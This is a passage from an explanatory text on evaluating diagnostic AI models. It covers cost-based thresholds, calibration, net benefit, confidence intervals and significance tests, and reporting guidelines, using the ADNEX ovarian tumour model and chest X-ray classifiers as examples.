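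People may weigh the harms differently. Van Calster and colleagues report that discussions with clinicians from several countries produced thresholds for advanced ovarian surgery from 5% (accepting 19 false positives per true positive) to 40% (accepting 1.5). The threshold also depends on the action, since an operation needs a stronger reason than an MRI scan does. Wynants and colleagues prefer telling patients their risk and letting them set their own threshold when there is time to talk.

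### What statistical criteria assume

Researchers often choose the threshold that maximises a statistical measure instead. Each such choice implies a ratio of benefit to harm, because a threshold t is only right if B/H equals (1 − t)/t. For the rare finding in the running example, with a prevalence of 5%, the implied ratios are very different:

| Measure maximised | Probability threshold | Implied benefit relative to harm | Score threshold | True positives | False positives |
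|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.50 | 1 | 0.9 | 15 | 0 |
| Kappa | 0.31 | 2.2 | 0.7 | 30 | 19 |
| Youden's J | 0.05 | 19 | 0.5 | 41 | 95 |

As explained earlier, accuracy is always highest at a threshold of one half, J at a threshold equal to the prevalence, and kappa at a threshold between the two. All three thresholds are therefore the same when the prevalence is one half.

The choice can matter a great deal. Wynants and colleagues report ADNEX's sensitivity and specificity at several thresholds in a data set where 41% of the tumours were malignant. Combined with their cost estimates, these give the following results per 1,000 women:

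| Threshold | Reason for choosing it | Missed cancers | Unnecessary interventions | Deaths or severe illness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | Costs | 8 | 230 | 80 |
| 31% | Fewest errors in these data | 49 | 89 | 105 |
| 41% | Prevalence | 70 | 71 | 121 |
| 50% | Default | 98 | 59 | 143 |

Established cut-offs can rest on similar hidden assumptions. Doctors commonly use a cut-off of 200 on the Risk of Malignancy Index, an older ovarian score. According to *Validation of models to diagnose ovarian cancer*, this cut-off corresponds to an average cancer risk of 45–50%, so using it implies that a missed cancer is hardly worse than a false alarm.

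Researchers also sometimes confuse the criteria for choosing a cut-off. *Developing and validating ultrasound‐based machine‐learning models incorporating radiomics features to predict malignancy* reports results at ADNEX's usual 10% and at the cut-off with the highest J. It describes the latter as giving the most correct classifications, but that is true only when half the cases are positive.

### Calibration

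A cost-based threshold works only if the model's probabilities are right. If they were right in the ADNEX data above, the threshold with the fewest errors would be close to 50%, but it was 31%. The published figures imply that roughly 60% of the women with a predicted risk between 31% and 50% had cancer.

Van Calster and colleagues distinguish four levels of calibration. Mean calibration requires only that the average predicted probability equals the prevalence. Weak calibration also requires that predictions are neither too extreme nor too close to the average. A model has moderate calibration if, among patients with a predicted risk of 20%, 20% have the disease, and likewise for every other predicted risk. Strong calibration requires this for every combination of patient characteristics, which is practically unachievable. A calibration plot, which shows observed frequencies against predicted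 probabilities, checks for moderate calibration.

The simplest way to correct badly calibrated scores, like those for the rare finding in the running example, is to replace each score with the observed share of positives among cases with scores in the same range. A more common method, logistic recalibration, converts each probability r to its log odds, log(r/(1 − r)), then shifts and rescales the log odds to fit the observed outcomes.

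### Why a threshold can fail at a new hospital

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can stay the same when calibration gets worse. *REDE* (2026), a study of genetic markers for cancer, explains that a change of equipment or patients can shift the scores of both classes across a fixed threshold without changing their order. Suppose a different X-ray machine lowers every score in the running example by 0.2. The AUC is still 0.926, but a threshold of 0.5 now gives the same classifications as 0.7 did before, so sensitivity drops from 0.82 to 0.60.

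Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, found a much larger drop in sensitivity in real data. They trained a model on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health and tested it on X-rays from Stanford. The average AUC over eight findings fell only from 0.857 to 0.824. For edema, the AUC at Stanford was above 0.82, but sensitivity at the original threshold fell from 0.424 to 0.008, as the model found one of 121 cases. Thresholds don't always become too strict, though. A second model's sensitivity for atelectasis rose from 0.495 to 0.700.

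The labels at the first hospital came from written reports and those at Stanford from radiologists' consensus, so some of these changes may be due to the different gold standards. That difference is unlikely to explain why the model missed 120 of 121 cases while still ranking patients well.

The remedy is to reset the threshold or recalibrate the probabilities with local cases, and then measure performance on other local cases. In *CalibCause* (2026), a model that grades diabetic retinopathy had a weighted kappa of 0.746 when its training data included images from the test source and 0.524 when it did not. Refitting the boundaries between grades on 200 local images raised kappa by about 0.07 to 0.09. The rest of the loss came from having less training data and from differences in the images, which changing the thresholds cannot correct.

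Resetting the threshold on local data still requires a sensible criterion. *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Glaucoma Detection CNNs* (2026) tested resets based on a tenth of the new images, often only 48 to 70, and chose the threshold with the highest Youden's J. This adapts the threshold to the new images but still gives sensitivity and specificity equal weight.

### Net benefit and decision curves

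Net benefit measures how much good a model does at a threshold t:

net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × t/(1 − t).

The factor t/(1 − t) is the harm of a false positive relative to the benefit of a true positive. At a threshold of 10%, nine false positives cancel out one true positive. A decision curve plots the model's net benefit over the range of thresholds that reasonable people might choose. It also plots the net benefit of acting on everyone and of acting on no one, the second of which is always 0.

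Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none*, shows that a model is better than acting on no one if its positive predictive value is above the threshold t. It is better than acting on everyone if the share of positives among the patients it doesn't flag is below t. A model that overestimates risk can fail the first condition, and one that underestimates risk can fail the second.

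The next table shows net benefit for the rare finding, in true positives per 1,000 patients. The second column shows the net benefit when the hospital mistakes the raw scores for probabilities.

| Threshold | Raw scores | Recalibrated scores | Acting on everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.8 | 30.4 | −56 |
| 30% | −36.4 | 21.9 | −357 |
| 50% | −54.0 | 15.0 | −900 |

With the raw scores and a threshold of 30%, the model flags 235 patients, of whom only 19% have the finding. The hospital would do better without the model, even though its AUC is 0.926. After recalibration, the model is useful at all three thresholds.

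### The ovarian tumour case

Van Calster and colleagues tested ADNEX on 894 women who were due to have surgery for an ovarian tumour, of whom 434 had cancer. The AUC was 0.91. The decision was between advanced surgery, which is meant for cancer, and a more conservative operation. At the recommended threshold of 10%, the results were:

| | Malignant | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of 10% or more | 414 | 164 | 578 |
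| Risk below 10% | 20 | 296 | 316 |
| Total | 434 | 460 | 894 |

Sensitivity is 414/434, or 0.95, and specificity is 296/460, or 0.64. Observed agreement is 0.794 and chance agreement is 0.496, so kappa is 0.298/0.504, or 0.59. Net benefit is 414/894 − (164/894)/9, or 0.44.

ADNEX has a net benefit of 0.44, close to the maximum of 0.49 (the prevalence), but advanced surgery for everyone would have a net benefit of 0.43. Compared with that strategy, using ADNEX spares 296 women an unnecessary advanced operation but misses 20 cancers. If missing one cancer is as harmful as nine unnecessary operations, avoiding 296 operations offsets about 33 missed cancers, so the model's net advantage is equivalent to finding 13 more cancers among 894 women. This advantage is modest at this threshold, and it would be larger for someone who considered unnecessary surgery more harmful.

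ADNEX also underestimated the risks in these women. Its probabilities added up to about 353 cancers, 81 fewer than the actual number. Adjusting the predictions so that their average matched the observed rate would raise a predicted risk of 10% to about 20%. The size of the underestimation seems to vary, because *Validation of models to diagnose ovarian cancer* found only slight underestimation overall, with differences between centres. A meta-analysis, *ADNEX risk prediction model for diagnosis of ovarian cancer*, found an AUC of 0.93 and concluded that the model was clinically useful at the 10% threshold, although most of the studies it covered had a high risk of bias.

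### Why better probabilities lowered kappa

Van Calster and colleagues then recalibrated ADNEX on the same women and kept the threshold at 10%. The counts in the last column below follow from the rates they report.

| | Original | Recalibrated |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.133 | 0.118 |
| True positives | 414 | 427 |
| False positives | 164 | 269 |
| Accuracy | 0.79 | 0.69 |
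| Youden's J | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Kappa | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| Net benefit | 0.443 | 0.444 |

Recalibration improved the probabilities but lowered kappa by a third. It raised most of the predicted risks, which moved another 118 women above the threshold. Of these, 13 had cancer and 105 didn't. Net benefit rose slightly, because that is about eight false positives per true positive and the threshold allows up to nine.

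Kappa, accuracy and J don't use this exchange rate. Because nearly half of the women had cancer, all three are highest at a threshold close to 50%. The original model underestimated risk, so its 10% threshold was in effect about 20%, which happened to be closer to 50%.

A measure is proper if wrong probabilities cannot have a better expected score than the correct ones. The Brier score is strictly proper because only the correct probabilities achieve the best expected score. Net benefit, like the AUC, is only semi-proper. According to *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models*, every classification measure is improper at thresholds other than 0.5 or the prevalence.

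A simulation by Van Calster and colleagues shows that an improper measure can be higher for distorted probabilities than for correct ones. They generated 2,000 data sets in which the correct probabilities were known and 30% of the patients had the disease. At a threshold of 10%, the correct probabilities had a kappa of 0.09 and a net benefit of 0.231. They then distorted the probabilities by doubling the log odds and subtracting 1. Kappa rose to 0.34, while net benefit fell to 0.161, well below the 0.227 from treating everyone. With this distortion, a threshold of 10% flags only patients whose true risk is at least 35%, which is close to the 37% that the formula gives for the threshold with the highest kappa.

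If the threshold reflects the clinical consequences of errors, a higher kappa doesn't mean that the model's probabilities or the resulting decisions are better. *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently* reaches a similar conclusion about the F score, the family of measures that includes F1, and recommends net benefit alongside discrimination and calibration.

### Manski's objection to ROC analysis

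In *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, the econometrician Charles Manski (2026) derives a treatment threshold from the patient's expected welfare, as above, and argues that true and false positive rates don't help a doctor to apply it. The doctor knows the test result and wants the probability that the patient is ill, whereas sensitivity is the probability of a positive result in someone already known to be ill. Manski writes that he is "not aware of any use of the ROC that coherently informs clinical decisions".

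Manski suspects that researchers prefer sensitivity and specificity partly because they are easier to measure. Predictive values require knowing who is ill in a representative sample of patients, while researchers can estimate sensitivity and specificity in special groups. Converting sensitivity and specificity into predictive values works only if they also hold for ordinary patients and the prevalence is known. When the prevalence is unknown, Manski recommends reporting a range of predictive values.

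He is right about the doctor with a single patient. A hospital choosing a threshold for all its patients has a different problem, and there the two rates do help. Net benefit is

pt − (1 − p)f × H/B,

where t is now the sensitivity and f the false positive rate. The best point on an ROC curve is therefore where its slope falls below (1 − p)/p × H/B. For the rare finding, with a benefit nine times the harm, this is 19/9, or 2.1. The curve in the running example has a slope of 2.75 just before the point for threshold 0.5 and 0.8 just after it, so 0.5 is the best threshold. This is a coherent use of the ROC curve, though it needs the prevalence and the costs as well.

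Van Calster and colleagues agree with much of Manski's argument. They call sensitivity and specificity "largely theoretical measures", consider predictive values more practical, and say that the threshold should come from medical consequences. They still include the AUC in their core set, with calibration and net benefit, because it helps explain why a model has a low net benefit. If the AUC is high, recalibration may be enough. If the AUC is also low, the model needs better information about the patients.

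For a hospital that already knows its threshold and has representative patients, Manski's view is more useful, and net benefit matters more than the AUC. Developers rarely know every threshold at which people will use their model, so they have a good reason to report the AUC as well.

Manski also rejects mean squared error, because an error in a probability harms a patient only if it leads to the wrong decision. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial answer. It shows that the Brier score, which is the mean squared error of predicted probabilities, is proportional to the average harm of a model's decisions if every ratio of harm to benefit is equally plausible. Since many of those ratios are absurd for a given disease, the paper proposes averaging only over a plausible range of thresholds, such as 5% to 20%.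 Like Hand's remedy for the AUC, this requires people to state in advance how they weigh the harms of different errors.

### Sensitivity targets

Hospitals and researchers often set a target such as "at least 90% sensitivity" instead of weighing missed cases against false alarms. In the running example, the threshold has to drop from 0.5 to 0.3 to reach this target for either finding. As shown earlier, this is worthwhile for the common finding if detecting one more case justifies at least 1.25 more false alarms. For the rare finding, the lower threshold detects 4 more cases but produces 95 more false alarms, so each extra case detected has to justify at least 24. Setting the same target for both findings therefore assumes very different levels of harm from a missed case relative to a false alarm.

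A threshold that meets a target on one dataset may not meet it elsewhere. *Where slide-level foundation-model classifiers fail on atypical breast lesions* (2026) set a threshold for a sensitivity of at least 94% on one collection of tissue slides and applied it unchanged at a hospital. The researchers also tested resetting the threshold on local slides, with a target of 90%.

Fixing the sensitivity is easier to justify when comparing models than when choosing a threshold. *Validation of models to diagnose ovarian cancer* reports that, at 90% sensitivity, specificity was 69% for the Risk of Malignancy Index and 87% for ADNEX with a blood marker. Both tests find the same share of cancers at that sensitivity, so ADNEX is better there, however missed cancers are weighed against false positives.

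### Limited capacity for follow-up

The cost-based rule assumes that doctors can act on every patient above the threshold. In *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, Singh, Shah and Vickers (2023) show how the net benefit shrinks when resources are limited, for example when an intensive care unit has only three free beds. They call what remains the realized net benefit.

Suppose a hospital considers a true positive for the rare finding worth nine false positives. It should then use a score threshold of 0.5 and flag 136 of every 1,000 patients. If it can follow up only 49, the result depends on which 49:

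| Strategy | True positives | False positives | Net benefit per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow up all 136 | 41 | 95 | 30.4 |
| Follow up the 49 with the highest scores | 30 | 19 | 27.9 |
| Follow up 49 of the 136 in order of arrival | 15 | 34 | 11.0 |

Choosing the patients with the highest scores preserves most of the benefit. If patients arrive one at a time and can't wait for a ranking, the hospital can get nearly the same result by raising the threshold to 0.7.

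When the number of places is fixed, calibration matters less, because the hospital needs only the order of the scores. Flores and colleagues show that precision, sensitivity and net benefit then all rank models in the same way, since each extra true positive replaces a false positive. But if the hospital can add places and doing so has drawbacks, it has to weigh harms against benefits again. Singh and colleagues describe a case in which surgical beds can be converted into intensive care beds for patients at very high risk. This recovers some of the lost benefit, but a false positive in a converted bed does more harm, so those beds need a higher threshold.

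## Sampling error and tests of difference

The running example's sensitivity of 0.82 for the rare finding comes from only 50 patients. Another 50 patients from the same population would give a somewhat different figure, even with the same model, threshold and experts. The standard error measures how much an estimate typically varies between test sets of the same size. A 95% confidence interval, often the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, comes from a method that produces an interval containing the true value for about 95% of test sets.

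### The number of positives limits precision

The two findings have the same sensitivity, false positive rate and AUC, but very different intervals:

| | Rare finding (50 positives, 950 negatives) | Common finding (500 of each) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.82 (0.69 to 0.90) | 0.82 (0.78 to 0.85) |
| False positive rate | 0.10 (0.08 to 0.12) | 0.10 (0.08 to 0.13) |
| AUC | 0.926 (0.875 to 0.976) | 0.926 (0.909 to 0.943) |

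Both test sets contain 1,000 X-rays, but as Lovell and colleagues point out, a large test set can still contain few cases of a particular class. They recommend looking at the counts a future test might produce. If we start with no view about the model's sensitivity and then see it detect 41 of 50 patients, their method predicts that it will detect between about 32 and 47 of the next 50.

The intervals for the AUC use a formula from Hanley and McNeil. With A for the AUC, the square of the standard error is

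[A(1 − A) + (n₊ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₋ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)]/(n₊n₋).

Q₁ is the chance that two random positives both score above one random negative, and Q₂ is the chance that one random positive scores above two random negatives. Hanley and McNeil found that Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A) work well for several differently shaped score distributions. In the example, Q₁ is 0.862 and Q₂ is 0.890, so the standard error is 0.026 for the rare finding and 0.009 for the common one.

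Except in very small test sets, the formula is close to (Q₂ − A²)/n₊ + (Q₁ − A²)/n₋. For the rare finding, this is 0.033/50 + 0.005/950, and the first term makes up 99% of the total. Adding 8,550 negatives would therefore leave the standard error at 0.026, while adding 50 positives would reduce it to 0.018.

A symmetric interval is less suitable when the AUC is close to 1, because the estimate has more room to fall than to rise. In simulations, Hanley and McNeil found that such estimates were skewed towards 0.5. One solution is to calculate the interval for the log odds of the AUC and convert it back. For the rare finding, this gives 0.857 to 0.963 instead of 0.875 to 0.976.

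### A standard error for kappa

The simplest standard error for kappa is

√[observed agreement × (1 − observed agreement)/N]/(1 − chance agreement).

For the rare finding at threshold 0.5, the standard error of kappa is √(0.896 × 0.104/1,000)/0.172, or 0.056, and the 95% interval runs from 0.29 to 0.51. This interval includes values that Landis and Koch's scale labels "fair" and others it labels "moderate".

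The simple formula treats chance agreement as a known number, although the evaluators estimated it from the same patients. The full large-sample formula accounts for this and gives a standard error of 0.046, so the simple interval is over a fifth wider than necessary. If the evaluators had fixed the number of positives in advance, the standard error would be 0.035.

The simple formula does worse in small or lopsided samples. For the left eyes of the 60 dogs described earlier, it gives an interval from −0.39 to 0.75, although kappa couldn't exceed 0.41 at the examiners' rates. When there are no errors, the formula gives a standard error of zero. The tool in the outpatient study had a kappa of 1.00 for tuberculosis, but a sample with five positives is too small to show that the tool never makes mistakes.

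### The bootstrap

The bootstrap works for kappa, the AUC and averages over labels. From 1,000 cases, a computer draws 1,000 at random with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all. Each case keeps its scores and gold-standard labels. The computer calculates the measure on this new sample and repeats the process thousands of times. The range containing the middle 95% of the results is called the percentile interval.

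Van Calster and colleagues used 1,000 such samples for the ovarian tumour model ADNEX. Its AUC of 0.91 on 894 women had an interval from 0.89 to 0.93, and the Hanley–McNeil formula gives the same interval.

André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, tested how reliable such intervals are, using the outputs of 19 models on 12 image classification tasks. They fitted a smooth distribution to each model's outputs on each task and treated it as the truth. They then drew thousands of artificial test sets of various sizes from these distributions and counted how often the intervals contained the true value. Reliable intervals needed from a few dozen to several thousand cases, depending on the measure and the task. The "basic" bootstrap, which flips the percentile interval around the original estimate, was usually the least reliable version. André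 and colleagues didn't test kappa, but they did test the closely related Matthews correlation.

They also found that macro averages need more cases than micro averages, as we would expect, because macro averages give small classes the same weight as large ones. Given the pooling trap described earlier, this isn't a reason to prefer the micro average.

The bootstrap can't show kinds of error that are absent from the data. For tuberculosis in the outpatient study, nearly every resample would give a kappa of 1.00, so the interval would have no width. For pneumothorax, which had one positive, about 37% of resamples would contain no positives, leaving the AUC undefined. Researchers who bootstrap a macro average need to decide in advance how to handle such labels.

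The computer should draw patients rather than individual X-rays, because X-rays of the same patient tend to be easy or hard together and so provide less information than the same number from different patients. Suppose the 1,000 X-rays came from 250 patients with four each, and the correlation between a model's errors on two X-rays of the same patient was 0.5. For estimating accuracy, they would provide only as much information as 1,000/(1 + 3 × 0.5) = 400 independent X-rays, and the true standard error would be 58% larger than one calculated as if all 1,000 were independent. This problem arises in real datasets such as CheXpert, which has an average of 3.4 X-rays per patient.

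The same rule applies to labels, so each time the computer draws a patient, it should include all of that patient's images and labels. Treating the labels as independent cases makes the interval too narrow, as in the CT study of 16 findings.

### Comparing two models on the same cases

Detecting a small difference between two AUCs takes many cases. Hanley and McNeil calculated the numbers required when two models are tested on different patients. A one-sided test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference between AUCs of 0.825 and 0.90 if each model is tested on 176 positives and 176 negatives. Detecting a difference between 0.925 and 0.95 with the same probability takes 710 of each per model.

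Testing both models on the same patients is much more efficient, because an unusually hard set of patients lowers both AUCs. DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson published the standard method for this in 1988. It starts with a single model:

1. For each positive, find the share of negatives that score lower, counting ties as half.
2. For each negative, find the share of positives that score higher, again counting ties as half.
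3. Divide the variance of the first set of shares by the number of positives, and the variance of the second set by the number of negatives.
4. Add the two results and take the square root to get the standard error of the AUC.

For the rare finding, if scores between neighbouring thresholds count as tied, this gives √(0.0226/50 + 0.0105/950), or 0.022, slightly less than the 0.026 from the Hanley–McNeil formula. That formula assumes a particular shape for the score distributions instead of using the scores themselves.

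To compare two models, we calculate each patient's share under both models and subtract one from the other. We use the variances of these differences to calculate the standard error of the difference between the AUCs. A difference in AUC that is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero is significant at the 5% level.

Suppose two models' AUCs each have a standard error of 0.026. If the models are tested on separate patients, the AUCs must differ by at least 0.072 for the difference to be significant. If they are tested on the same patients and the two estimates have a correlation of 0.8, a difference of 0.032 is enough. Two models can therefore differ significantly even though their confidence intervals overlap.

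DeLong's method compares rankings. To compare yes-or-no decisions at fixed thresholds, evaluators can use McNemar's test, which looks only at the cases that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. Suppose a second model detects 35 of the 50 patients with the rare finding, compared with 41 for the original:

| | Second model detects | Second model misses |
|---|---|---|
| Original detects | 33 | 8 |
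| Original misses | 2 | 7 |

The 40 patients on whom the models agree provide no evidence about which model is more sensitive. If the models were equally sensitive, the other ten should split like ten tosses of a fair coin, and a split at least as uneven as 8 to 2 would happen 11% of the time. The difference of 12 percentage points in sensitivity is therefore not statistically significant with 50 positives. With ten times as many patients and the same proportions, the split would be 80 to 20, which would almost never happen by chance.

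Evaluators should run the test separately on positives and negatives, because running it on all cases together compares accuracy. For the rare finding, the original model's 95 false alarms would then outweigh its 41 true positives, and a model that never flags anyone would score as significantly more accurate (p < 0.00001).

The bootstrap can compare two models' kappas or macro averages. For each resample of patients, the computer calculates the measure for both models and records the difference. If the confidence interval for the difference excludes zero, the models differ significantly on that measure.

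### Choosing the threshold on the test data

Confidence intervals account for chance in which patients are in the test set, but they normally assume that the threshold was fixed beforehand. If researchers try every threshold on the test data and report the best one, it will be the best partly by chance, and the results will look better than they should.

Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, measured this effect with real data. They combined 100 studies of a depression questionnaire and treated the 44,503 participants as a population. Of these participants, 10% had major depression. The cut-off with the highest Youden's J in this population was 8. They then drew 1,000 small studies from the population at each of four sizes and chose the best cut-off in each study. The table shows the average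 error in percentage points, compared with the population's results at a cut-off of 8. The last column is the sum of the two before it.

| Participants per study | Sensitivity | Specificity | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +6.4 | +0.6 | +7.0 |
| 200 | +4.9 | −0.3 | +4.6 |
| 500 | +2.2 | 0.0 | +2.2 |
| 1,000 | +1.8 | −0.6 | +1.2 |

With 100 participants, about ten of whom were depressed, the cut-off that appeared best ranged from 2 to 21. With 1,000 participants, it still ranged from 5 to 11. When Levis and colleagues used a cut-off of 8 in every study, the average error was below one percentage point at every sample size.

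These figures probably understate how far a clinic's results would fall short of the study's. They compare each study's result with that of the best cut-off in the population, but the clinic would use the study's cut-off, which usually performs worse.

The AUC doesn't have this problem, because calculating it doesn't require choosing a threshold. *Beyond Modified Transudates*, a study of a test for a viral disease in cats, resampled its data 3,000 times. The threshold with the highest J ranged from 3.62 to 17.42 in the middle 95% of samples, while the AUC stayed between 0.924 and 0.990.

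Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing the threshold on separate patients and not changing it afterwards. If there are few separate patients, the threshold may still be poor, but the test data will give an unbiased estimate of its performance. If there are too few patients to split, researchers can choose a new threshold in each bootstrap sample, measure how much worse it performs on the original data than in that sample, and subtract the average drop from the reported result. Levis and colleagues also recommend reporting results for every threshold, so that readers don't see only the best one.

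### Many labels

Researchers who compare two models on each of 14 labels have 14 chances to find a difference. If the models are equally good on every label and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each label needs a p-value below 0.05/14, or 0.0036. Holm's method is less strict but gives the same protection. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/14, the next smallest with 0.05/13 and so on, and stops at the first one that isn't small enough. André and colleagues instead controlled the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among the significant results, across their 3,078 tests. This approach is better suited to finding labels worth investigating than to claiming that a model is superior on a particular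 label.

Confidence intervals need a similar adjustment if readers will look through all 14 for the best or worst label. With Bonferroni's correction, each interval extends 2.91 standard errors on either side of the estimate instead of 1.96, so the margin for the rare finding's AUC grows from 0.051 to 0.075. These intervals are wider than necessary because findings on the same X-ray are often related. A bootstrap that resamples whole patients can account for this. In each resample, the computer records the largest change in any label's result from its original value, measured in standard errors. The 95th percentile of these largest changes then replaces 2.91.

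Researchers can avoid most of these corrections by naming one main comparison in advance, such as the macro AUC, and presenting the results for individual labels as exploratory.

### Several readers

When a study compares doctors with and without a model's help, its results depend on which doctors took part as well as which patients. Multi-reader multi-case analysis accounts for both. In the usual design, every doctor interprets every case both with and without the model.

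Suppose five readers' AUCs change by +0.06, +0.04, +0.01, 0.00 and −0.01 when they use a model, an average gain of 0.02. If the standard error from sampling patients is 0.008, the 95% interval for these five readers runs from 0.004 to 0.036, and the gain is significant. Generalizing to other readers means also counting the variation between readers, which alone gives a standard error of 0.013. With only five readers, the multiplier is 2.78 instead of 1.96, so the interval is at least as wide as −0.016 to 0.056. Because this interval includes zero, the study shows that the model helped these five readers on average but doesn't show that it would help others.

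More patients wouldn't solve this, because the differences between readers would remain. The same applies when researchers compare a model working alone with a group of doctors. Although the model gives the same answers every time, another group of doctors would perform differently, so the test has to allow for variation between doctors.

### "No significant difference" does not mean equivalent

Hanley and McNeil warned in 1982 that a small study can easily miss a real difference. Researchers still often conclude that a model is as good as experts because a test found no significant difference.

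Suppose a model and a radiologist each detect 41 of the 50 patients with the rare finding, and each detects five that the other misses. The observed difference in sensitivity is zero, and McNemar's test gives a p-value of 1. But the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −12 to +12 percentage points, so the model's sensitivity could be much lower or much higher than the radiologist's.

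To show that a model is not meaningfully worse, researchers have to decide beforehand how large a deficit they would accept. They can claim non-inferiority only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies above that limit. For equivalence, the interval also has to lie below an upper limit. If the model and the radiologist were equally good but disagreed on a fifth of the positives, a study with an acceptable deficit of five percentage points would need about 630 positives for an 80% chance of showing non-inferiority. At a prevalence of 5%, that means testing more than 12,000 patients, unless the researchers collect extra positives.

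### What reporting guidelines ask for

According to André and colleagues, the FDA requires companies to report confidence intervals when they submit AI devices for approval. Research papers are less consistent. Marconi and Cabitza (2025), in *Show and tell*, searched nine leading medical informatics journals from 2010 to 2023 and found that only 0.3% of papers on machine learning dealt with uncertainty. That figure surely understates how many papers report intervals, because the search looked for phrases like "uncertainty quantification" in titles, abstracts and keywords, and would miss a paper that simply gave a confidence interval for its AUC.

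STARD, one of two families of guidelines that cover diagnostic AI, is for studies of diagnostic accuracy. Researchers following its 2015 checklist, which the EQUATOR Network distributes, should separate cut-offs they specified in advance from exploratory ones, justify their choice of reference standard, and report the precision of their estimates. *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies* explains that this version did not address the problems specific to AI. Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues (2025) published the AI version in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists, Items, Guidelines*, a review of such checklists, criticises STARD-AI for its length and its lack of detailed instructions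 for authors.

TRIPOD is for prediction models, including those that estimate the probability of a diagnosis. Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, replaced the 2015 version with a checklist of 27 items. These are the requirements that matter most here:

| Subject | What researchers should report |
|---|---|
| Gold standard | How and when they assessed the outcome, and any blinding; if it required judgement, the assessors' qualifications and demographic characteristics |
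| Threshold | The reasons for any classification and how they found the thresholds |
| Sample size | How they arrived at it and why it was sufficient |
| Precision | Confidence intervals for performance, including for key subgroups, and also in the abstract |
| Clusters | Any differences in performance that they examined between hospitals or countries |

The checklist has two notable gaps. Its item on thresholds applies only to studies that develop a model, so researchers who test an existing product don't have to explain its threshold under that item. The checklist also has no item on how well the assessors agreed with each other, which readers need to know to interpret a model's kappa.

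Collins and colleagues stress that TRIPOD+AI covers how researchers report a study, not how they should conduct it. Researchers who chose a model's threshold on the test data can still follow the checklist if they report it.
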